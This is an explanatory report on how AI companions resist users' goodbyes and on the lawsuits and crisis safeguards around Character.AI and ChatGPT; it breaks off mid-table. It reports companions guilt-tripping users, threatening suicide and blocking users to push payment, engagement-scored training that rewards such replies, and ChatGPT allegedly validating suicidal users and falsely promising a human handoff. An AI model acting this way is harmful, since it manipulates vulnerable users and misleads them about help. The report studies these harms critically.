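*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of longer relationships, suggests that guilt does work on some people. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

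Many companions sent messages asking users to look after them. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped discussing his studies and asked about that instead. A woman using another app had to swear repeatedly that she loved her companion because it kept replying that it didn't believe her.

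Companions also claimed to understand users when other people didn't. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not see how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand. Chen and Hiniker found that companions ended nearly every message with a question, even after users said they felt better.

The worst case involved a woman who was dating a Character.AI companion that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the threat scared her enough to put her off AI relationships.

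One companion would "block" its user after an argument. Her attempts to win it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay to continue. Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

Sixteen volunteers, recruited mostly through online forums, can't show how common any of this is. The paper also says that the companions are "designed" to hold on to users, which users' accounts cannot establish. But people in the interviews describe feeling responsible for a chatbot's feelings, which a 15-minute experiment could hardly have produced.

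### One farewell, two replies

Suppose a user writes, "I should go, my sister's here for dinner. Today was awful." A manipulative companion might reply, "Already? She won't understand what today was like. I do." An acceptable reply would be, "That sounds like a hard day. Enjoy dinner with your sister."

Both replies adapt to the same feeling, and the manipulative one may even seem more attentive, so better emotion recognition would not prevent manipulation and could make it more effective. In the acceptable reply, the feeling affects only the wording. The manipulative reply uses the bad day to reopen a decision the user has already made, and relies on a claim about the sister that the chatbot has no grounds for.

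This suggests that a system may let a user's feelings shape how it speaks, but if it tries to change the user's decision, it should openly give a true reason and accept the answer. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" fails because it hides the reason. "Your train is cancelled" might delay the user for just as long, but it gives them information they need to decide.

The rule applies whether or not the operator profits, so a charity's chatbot could break it too. A company that gains when users stay longer has a motive to manipulate them, which makes its explanations less believable.

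### Hard cases

The rule is hardest to apply when a goodbye sounds final. A reply such as "Before you go, are you thinking about suicide?" deliberately delays the user's exit and responds to their emotional state, but the rule still allows it because the reason for the delay is true and obvious, and the user can decline to answer. The aim should be to connect the user with a person who can help, so a longer chat is not a success in itself.

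It would be wrong for a chatbot to say "Please don't leave, I need you," even if the company used the line only to protect people. Even if a lie is justified when it saves a life, the chatbot could ask an honest question instead, and there is little reason to think the lie would work better. Of the five tactics, neediness kept people in the chat for the shortest time, although those people were not in danger. The line would also make someone in crisis feel responsible for the chatbot.

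A company could abuse the exception for welfare checks by describing every delay as one. It should ask only when the conversation contains some sign of danger, and it should record what prompted the question. If most checks lead to more ordinary chat and hardly any lead to help, the company is either misreading its users or using their safety as an excuse to keep them talking. Because systems often misread emotion, many checks will reach people who are fine, but answering one direct question takes only a few seconds.

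In role-play, an adult may want a jealous vampire who begs them to stay, and the rule shouldn't forbid that. But closing the app isn't part of the story, so the begging should stop when the user really means to leave. "I have to go" can be ambiguous, but if the chatbot wrongly treats it as real, the user loses only a little immersion.

Sometimes users want a chatbot to resist their goodbye. A student might ask it to keep them working until an essay is done. If they then try to leave, the chatbot could say, "You asked me to remind you that there's one paragraph left." This appeals to the student's own reason for staying, and they can still choose to leave.

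Ordinary affection is harder to judge. A companion that writes "I'll miss you" claims a feeling without pressing the user to stay. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) considers such claims deceptive in themselves and argues that a companion can be supportive without them. Luria also doubts that reminding users they are talking to software solves the problem, since most already know this and respond socially anyway. As a compromise, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) recommends keeping simulated emotion off unless the user turns it on. That respects people who knowingly want an affectionate companion, but someone who turns on affection has not agreed to let the company use it to stop them leaving.

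### Where the behaviour comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether companies wrote these tactics into their products, trained models in a way that produced them, or failed to remove them.

The argument that companies designed this resistance deliberately rests mainly on incentives, since the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and paid extras. But the audit results don't fit that explanation neatly. Chai carried advertisements and resisted the fewest farewells of the five apps, while Replika carried none and resisted more than twice as many. Subscriptions also give companies less reason to prolong a conversation than to discourage a cancellation, because extra messages use computing power and bring in no extra fee.

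No company is known to have instructed its chatbots to make departing users feel guilty. The nearest thing to internal evidence is a set of documents from Alignerr, a contractor that helped Meta train chatbots to message users first. Business Insider reported on them in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). According to the guidelines, the project would "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. Meta said the chatbot would not write again if the user ignored its message.

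The sample message in the guidelines came from a film chatbot that asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks. This is harmless under the rule above, since it doesn't play on the user's feelings and the user can ignore it. By contrast, while one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was visiting her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent her notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it.

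One weakness in Meta's limits was that a chatbot could bring up a sensitive subject once the user had raised it, so a person who had confided in one about a divorce could receive an unprompted message about it. Meta's commercial motive also grew that autumn, when it connected AI chats to its advertising business. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reported an expert's prediction that bots designed to keep people talking would come next. The documents are evidence that Meta wanted to bring users back, but not that it chose to manipulate them.

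There is better evidence of how training on engagement could produce manipulative farewells. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the method that Chai's own developer used. They trained a second model to score possible replies. In the simplest version, the score estimated

R(reply) = P(user writes back | conversation so far, reply)

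The chatbot drafted several replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. In experiments, choosing replies this way made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

This way of scoring penalizes a good goodbye. A companion's "Enjoy dinner" counts as a failure if the user leaves without answering, while "You're leaving already?" counts as a success if the user answers "Yes, sorry, bye". Most people who answered Jessie's manipulative replies were repeating that they wanted to go, and this scoring would have counted all of those answers as engagement. The system could therefore learn to resist goodbyes even if nobody at the company had thought about them.

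Chai's low rate in the audit is evidence against this explanation, at least as a complete one. The company may have changed its method in the two years between the studies, and the other apps may train more heavily on engagement. Comparing one app's replies before and after training on engagement would test the explanation better than comparing different apps.

A model can also pick up these tactics by imitating human writing. Irvine and colleagues first trained their chatbot on novels, because ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. Lovers in novels often beg each other to stay. A companion that writes "\*Grabs you by the arm\*" is using the style of written role-play, and that style is hard to explain by engagement training alone. Imitation probably supplies the tactics, and engagement training would then make the ones that users reply to more common.

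### What each explanation means for the provider

If a company wrote these tactics into the app's instructions, it intended to pressure users and is clearly responsible. If the app learned them through training for engagement, the company may not have wanted guilt trips, but it chose a measure of success that penalises letting people go. It could fix this by excluding everything after a farewell from the scoring.

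A company whose model resists goodbyes only because it imitates fiction has the best excuse, but only until it learns of the problem. Joshi and colleagues accept that manipulative behaviour can emerge without anyone intending it, but note that differences between platforms suggest design choices matter. Since August 2025, any provider has been able to read how companion apps respond to farewells and cheaply repeat the test on its own product. Farewells are also easy to detect. De Freitas and colleagues found that a list of 60 phrases worked well, though a company could use the same list to decide when to send messages that discourage users from leaving.

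A minute and a half of unwanted conversation would not count as damage in a negligence claim. The claim would be stronger if a companion had kept someone from sleep or friends for months, or had threatened suicide to stop them leaving. Ordinary cases fit better under rules that don't require proof of injury, such as China's ban on obstructing a user's exit from human-like AI services or the European Union's ban on certain manipulative techniques. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics also match the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, designs that impair consumers' autonomy.

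## Whether the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT owe users a duty of care

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had used the app for about ten months. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that, if Garcia's allegations were true, the company had owed him a duty of care. Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT now want California's courts to reach the same conclusion.

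### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, the founders' former employer, to which they later returned. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. A ruling on such a motion decides only whether a claim may proceed on the facts alleged. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore gives Garcia's account of the facts, which no jury ever tested.

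According to Garcia, Sewell talked mainly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones* and became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who knew nothing about the app and blamed social media. In one exchange, Sewell told a character that he felt meaningless but would keep living so they could be together again. The character then asked him to "stay loyal to me" and ignore other women.

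In their last exchange, Sewell suggested that he could "come home" right away, and the character encouraged him. A classifier that checks one message at a time would probably not flag those words. The earlier conversation could change their meaning, so a safeguard for a long relationship has to check the history as well.

The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty. People ordinarily have no legal duty to stop someone from harming himself unless they have taken custody of him, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son but argued that its control over the app should count instead. Judge Anne Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for that argument.

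Garcia succeeded on a broader rule. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), Florida's Supreme Court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew of the danger, partly because Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway reasoned that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and that they therefore had to reduce it or see that others took sufficient precautions.

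On this reasoning, Garcia did not have to show that anyone at the company knew her son was in trouble, because the duty came from releasing the app to the public. But the ruling doesn't settle which precautions would have been enough, so a jury could have accepted the duty and still decided that the company had met it. Courts in states with a narrower test might not find a duty.

Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims outright, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In her court, that claim typically requires offensive physical contact, which a chatbot can't make. In Florida, someone cruelly manipulated by a companion app would therefore probably have to rely on negligence, product liability or consumer law.

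### Product, service or speech

Garcia also claimed that the app was defective, and the defendants replied that it was a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. For example, a publisher might be liable for a book with toxic glue in its binding, but not for a plot that gives a reader a harmful idea. Conway drew a similar distinction, ruling that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

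The alleged design defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters' human mannerisms. According to the complaint, characters stuttered to seem nervous, and many insisted they were real people when asked. The same reasoning could cover adapting tone to a user's emotions, since softening a voice when a user sounds sad is more like programming a stutter than expressing an idea.

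Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but almost anything a chatbot writes depends on its design in some way, which weakens the distinction between design and content. Another court might want a closer link between the defects and the harm, such as evidence that an age check would have kept Sewell off the app.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller do for young male customers. But she wanted the defendants to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and they had mostly offered comparisons with video games and social media. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who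 asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool. At that stage, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

The judge left the First Amendment defence open, and a fuller argument later in the case might have succeeded. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In July 2025, the court refused the defendants permission for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

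The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed an agreement with the company, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other courts can cite Conway's reasoning but don't have to follow it.

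### Who carries the duty when the technology changes hands

Google told the court that it had not made or distributed Character.AI, but Judge Conway allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google, and that the app could not have existed without technology and specialised computing that Google supplied. If Character Technologies had only used techniques that Google had published, Google would not have counted as a supplier.

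Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. On knowledge, Garcia relied on Google's internal reports about the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier language model that Google had declined to release to the public. Routine business services don't count as substantial assistance, but Conway accepted that Garcia had alleged services tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

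*What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* (AI Laws) concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. But existing law may also discourage model developers from helping companion companies build their products. A developer that helps takes on more legal risk than one that sells the same access to every customer, although it also has a better chance of noticing that the characters have become manipulative.

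The question of who is responsible became more pressing when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its costs were probably a bigger problem than the lawsuits. Computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which cites 404 Media's report on the chief executive's declaration.

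The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally leaves past debts with the seller, so people whom the app has already injured may have to share what remains of the bankrupt company with its other creditors. The component claim therefore matters in practice, because it gives claimants a way to seek compensation from a solvent defendant such as Google.

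Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.AI's platform and models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for assets that include a perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

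A free and clear sale does not excuse the buyer from taking care of its own users. If releasing a risky app creates a duty, continuing to run it should too, and the new owner will know about the earlier deaths and lawsuits from its first day. Disney would be in a similar position if its licence covers the models and it uses them to build a chatbot. Disney could expect little help from the original developer, which will have sold its business.

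The new owner may also inherit warnings about particular people, because the data for sale includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged, according to a press release from California's attorney general reported in *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). They say the company had promised never to sell it, as reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

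The company replies that it is not selling to a data buyer. It says that users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, and that no accounts of under-18s will transfer. Garcia (2025) had complained to the US Senate about chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". If the sale closes, the new owner will get any profiles that exist of adult users.

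A buyer that has a list of at-risk users can hardly claim later that it could not foresee their distress. Deleting the list would protect their privacy, but the buyer might then miss the next crisis. The best compromise is probably to keep the scores for safety staff and forbid their use in advertising or in making the characters more engaging.

### The claims against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. On 3 February 2026 a judge put twelve cases under joint management as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), OpenAI supported this, while the Raines, who had sued first, opposed it. The order paused the cases and stopped further challenges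 to the complaints until a coordination trial judge took over.

The number of cases has since grown. At a hearing on 24 July, lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, some also naming Microsoft (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge had only begun to plan the litigation, which could last years. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the group.

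Federal courts may reach their own conclusions. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). Such cases also raise the question of whether a company must warn others about a dangerous user.

The families who asked for coordination blame the same features of ChatGPT in every case. They allege that its memory "stockpiled intimate personal details", that its mannerisms conveyed human-like empathy, and that its sycophancy mirrored and affirmed users' emotions. They also say it pressed people to continue and was available at any hour, so that it could replace human relationships. They argue that OpenAI was negligent in choosing these features without adequate testing, safeguards or warnings.

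The allegation about memory is the most useful of these for proving foreseeability. Garcia relied on a risk to users in general, but a system that stores months of one person's remarks about suicide gives its operator a way to foresee harm to that person. The parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin make this argument. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises their claim that ChatGPT accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while continuing to validate him. OpenAI could reply that storing a remark doesn't mean anyone at the company knew about it. That would be a good answer if the claim required actual knowledge, but negligence also covers what a company should have known.

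The claim about tone is harder to prove because expressing sympathy is usually harmless. The families would need to identify replies in which ChatGPT agreed with something dangerous. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment partly supports their claim, since it found that models trained to be warm made more mistakes with sad users. But those were factual mistakes, and the experiment did not test how models respond to suicidal thoughts.

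According to the petition, all eight of its cases concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update. But Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released that update, so his parents would need to show that GPT-4o was already too agreeable. OpenAI's admission that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time is more useful to the Raines than its apology for the update.

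The Shamblins allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, who had begun using it for homework, to cut himself off from other people. A jury could judge this allegation from the messages. The more general claim that a chatbot's constant availability replaces human relationships is weaker, because experiments so far have found only small effects on how much people socialise.

The Shamblins also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about a "handoff to a human" but did not connect their son to anyone. If true, this may be the easiest failure in the case to explain to a jury. A false promise of help can be worse than no promise, because a person who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere.

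### Whether California law imposes a duty

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. If the courts agree, the families could lose their strict product liability claims. Their negligence claims could survive, because service providers also have to take reasonable care.

California law imposes a general duty of ordinary care, but courts make exceptions for policy reasons. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counsel. This exception may help OpenAI, which could make the same argument about a general assistant that people choose to confide in.

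The comparison with *Nally* is imperfect. The main complaint there was that the pastors had failed to get the man help, whereas the families say that ChatGPT made their relatives worse. Courts are much more willing to impose a duty on someone who creates or increases a danger than on someone who fails to prevent it. Pastors also don't design their manner using ratings from hundreds of millions of people, and a company that does can test how its design affects users in distress.

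### Help offered more than 100 times

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI called his death a tragedy but said his full chat history shows that it was "not caused by ChatGPT". The company added that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

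As in the Gavalas case, the referrals are evidence of care, but their value depends on what the chatbot wrote after each one. They also make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that it could not foresee the danger. If the first 20 referrals changed nothing, a reasonable company might have tried something else. The significance of 100 referrals also depends heavily on whether they came in a few hundred messages or many thousands.

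Adam's history helps OpenAI because it suggests that he might have died whatever ChatGPT had written. But OpenAI knows this history because he described it to ChatGPT, so its system had the information that would have justified extra caution.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat the claim. A defendant's conduct can be a legal cause of harm without being the only one, and negligence law generally protects people who are more fragile than average. The jury would have to consider what would have happened if Adam had used a version of ChatGPT with reasonable safeguards, not if he had never used a chatbot, because nobody claims that OpenAI had a duty to refuse service to all users.

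One of the October cases may be a clearer test of causation. The father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led his son into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no other cause for his death. If both claims are true, OpenAI can't rely on earlier risk factors the way it does in *Raine*. It could still argue that families and police often miss signs of depression in teenagers.

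The families will also have trouble tracing a reply to a particular design choice. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. The families can't point to a faulty line of code, but they may not need to, because replaying the conversations with a safer version of ChatGPT could show whether the design raised the risk. The same test would suit the Gavalas case.

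### The main defences

A company can argue that the user misused the product by breaking its terms, for example by signing up without a parent's permission or by disguising a real suicide plan as fiction to get around a refusal. This defence is strongest where the misuse was hard to predict, but companies already test how their chatbots respond to suicidal users and can expect teenagers to ignore age limits. Contract terms are also a weak defence against minors, who can usually cancel their contracts. Megan Garcia cancelled the contract on behalf of her son Sewell, and Judge Conway let her related claim proceed.

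The company has a better argument when a user disguises his intent. If he says repeatedly that he is writing a novel, it may be reasonable for the chatbot to respond as though he is. The argument is weaker if he has also told the chatbot that he wants to die, particularly if the system retains both conversations. If the user and the company are both at fault, a jury may be able to reduce the damages rather than decide entirely for one side.

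Companies can also argue, following the traditional view, that suicide breaks the causal link. This argument is harder to maintain once a court has found a duty based on the risk of suicide, because it would make little sense to require precautions against a danger and then excuse the company because the danger came about. In *Garcia*, the defendants raised the issue by denying any duty to prevent self-harm, and they lost at that stage.

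Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin avoid this defence because they survived. They allege that ChatGPT caused delusional disorders. But the law limits compensation for psychological harm, so they will probably need medical evidence of an illness that goes beyond distress.

A successful speech defence would hurt the families' cases more because it could defeat negligence claims as well as product claims. The best argument for it is that courts have long protected films, games and books from suits over what they inspired people to do. A chatbot differs from a book because it answers one person and changes its answer when that person is upset, but its words may still be speech. A therapist's advice is also speech tailored to one person, yet a patient can sue a therapist for careless advice. Courts could treat a chatbot's output as speech and still require some care when it counsels someone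 in danger.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that someone else provided. National Law Review expects AI companies to try this defence, though Conway's order in *Garcia* does not mention it. The defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the replies, whereas a cruel message on a social network is written by another user.

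The defence would be most plausible for a character that another user created. On Character.AI, users can write a character's name, description and definition, so the company could argue that a threat or a declaration of love came from the user who wrote them. Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. A court might protect the company from liability for the user's description but hold it responsible for what the character says in conversation.

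Section 230 can also conflict with a speech defence, because a company seeking its protection has to say that the words came from somebody else. Google argues in the Gavalas case that deciding when Gemini should refuse to respond is an editorial judgment, which makes the output sound more like Google's own speech. Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech, so it never had to say whose speech it was.

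## How ChatGPT's conversations are monitored and when a human steps in

Several of the families suing OpenAI allege that its systems detected a person in danger and that nobody acted. OpenAI has published a series of posts since August 2025 describing what should happen in such cases. Its response to an alarming message depends on whether the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else, and on whether OpenAI has anyone to notify.

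### The path of a worrying message

When an adult tells ChatGPT that they plan to end their life, the language model responds first. OpenAI has trained it to recognise distress, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and point to help outside the chat. It can also use "safety summaries", OpenAI's term for notes that help it detect a risk of self-harm or violence that builds up over time. Sewell Setzer's last messages, for example, would have looked harmless to a system without that history.

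Other software also scans the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that analyse users' "content and behavior". It doesn't mention tone of voice, so these tools may miss a caller who sounds terrified but says ordinary things.

When the system detects acute distress, it may switch the user to another model. OpenAI began doing this in September 2025 because its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The switch could also change the chatbot's manner during a crisis. ChatGPT then shows local crisis lines and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it directs them to emergency help.

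OpenAI describes no further step for an adult who has not named a contact. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, given the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Its April 2026 account mentions the police only in cases of harm to others.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users choose another adult for OpenAI to notify if they seem at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If the automated system later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out to them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check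 in, but includes none of the conversation.

Telling the user first is respectful and may prompt them to call the contact themselves. But users can remove a contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if they do this during the review.

Parents may get a similar alert, also after human review, but only if they have linked their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations.

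When a user threatens other people, reviewers read the flagged messages in context and can close the account. They pass the more serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. A user can meet these criteria without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI notifies the police when the danger is "imminent and credible".

No reviewer joins the chat in any of these procedures. Escalation (passing a conversation to a human reviewer, a relative, a crisis service or the police) happens out of the user's sight. This makes the message about a "handoff to a human" that Zane Shamblin allegedly received even more misleading.

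Anthropic announced a simpler arrangement for its Claude app in December 2025. A classifier checks for signs of suicide or self-harm, and the app then shows a banner with crisis contacts. The banner should appear even if the model's reply is poor, but the user still has to contact the crisis service. Anthropic allowed only adults to use Claude at the time, so it had no parental alerts like OpenAI's. Teenagers use such products anyway, and Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns for children's safety online, found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people.

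### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's most detailed figures date from October 2025. OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm and judged that it followed the company's rules 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a set of 630 answers, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower.

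ChatGPT's safeguards are known to be weaker in long conversations. OpenAI compared the two versions on long exchanges in which a user repeatedly asked for self-harm instructions, and the newer model's safety held up better as the exchange went on. On another set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, OpenAI estimated that the newer model had "over 95% reliability".

That figure could refer to whole conversations or individual replies, a difference that would matter to families who blame months of conversation for a death. If 95% of whole conversations went well, the result is good for such a hard test. But if OpenAI counted individual replies and mistakes occurred independently, the chance of getting through 50 risky replies without a mistake would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

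The clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, so even a perfect score would partly depend on which clinicians OpenAI asked. These figures all measure what ChatGPT writes. They don't measure how many people in danger the crisis classifier misses, how often reviewers reject its alerts, or whether a notified friend reached the user in time.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

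Outsiders have tested part of the escalation system. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings it applies to accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. That October, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, published *ChatGPT for Teens*, which reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

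To test the alerts, the researchers created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. The "teenagers" talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert.

Four alerts arrived during separate tests that ran for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those subjects, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent can't be sure whether the danger is current.

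The institute concluded that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI objected that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers "didn't wait long enough", according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

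OpenAI's objection has some merit. The accounts that produced alerts had a history of crisis messages and had also been linked for weeks, so the test can't fully separate the two explanations. The institute doesn't report how many of the accounts that produced no alerts were past the activation period. A delay of about three hours is still a hazard for a parent who links the accounts because they are worried that evening, and OpenAI added the delay to its help pages only after the institute's tests.

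The institute also examined ChatGPT's replies. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for a referral to outside help.

| Share of replies to those prompts that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
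| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a crisis line fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for those about depression. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts included a follow-up question, often to check on the teenager's safety. Afterwards, only 13% did. Asking a direct question is one of the easiest precautions when a system is unsure how someone feels, so removing it looks like a step backwards.

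The clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT also erred by offering crisis or medical resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that didn't need them. Teenagers who see the same referral every time may stop reading it.

One monitoring failure also bears on how OpenAI trains its models. When a tester posing as a teenager wrote about going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies they preferred. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI knew that short-term approval can be a poor guide to what helps people, and it is a worse guide when the person may be psychotic.

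The tests didn't cover voice mode, and the underlying model may have changed between July and September, which would make the teen settings look responsible for changes they didn't cause. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, but that they have no control over its findings.

### Why so many alerts are wrong

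A company could catch more people in danger by setting its classifier to react to weaker signs, but it would also flag more people who are fine. Two numbers describe the trade-off. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. If p is the proportion of users at risk, the share of alerts that are right is

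(p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same rate would mean 1.8 million people a week. OpenAI has not published its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, so the table uses an assumed sensitivity of 95% and two possible specificities. The other assumptions are that there is one alert per user, that each alert takes five minutes to review, and that reviewers work 40 hours a week.

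| Weekly result | 99.9% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
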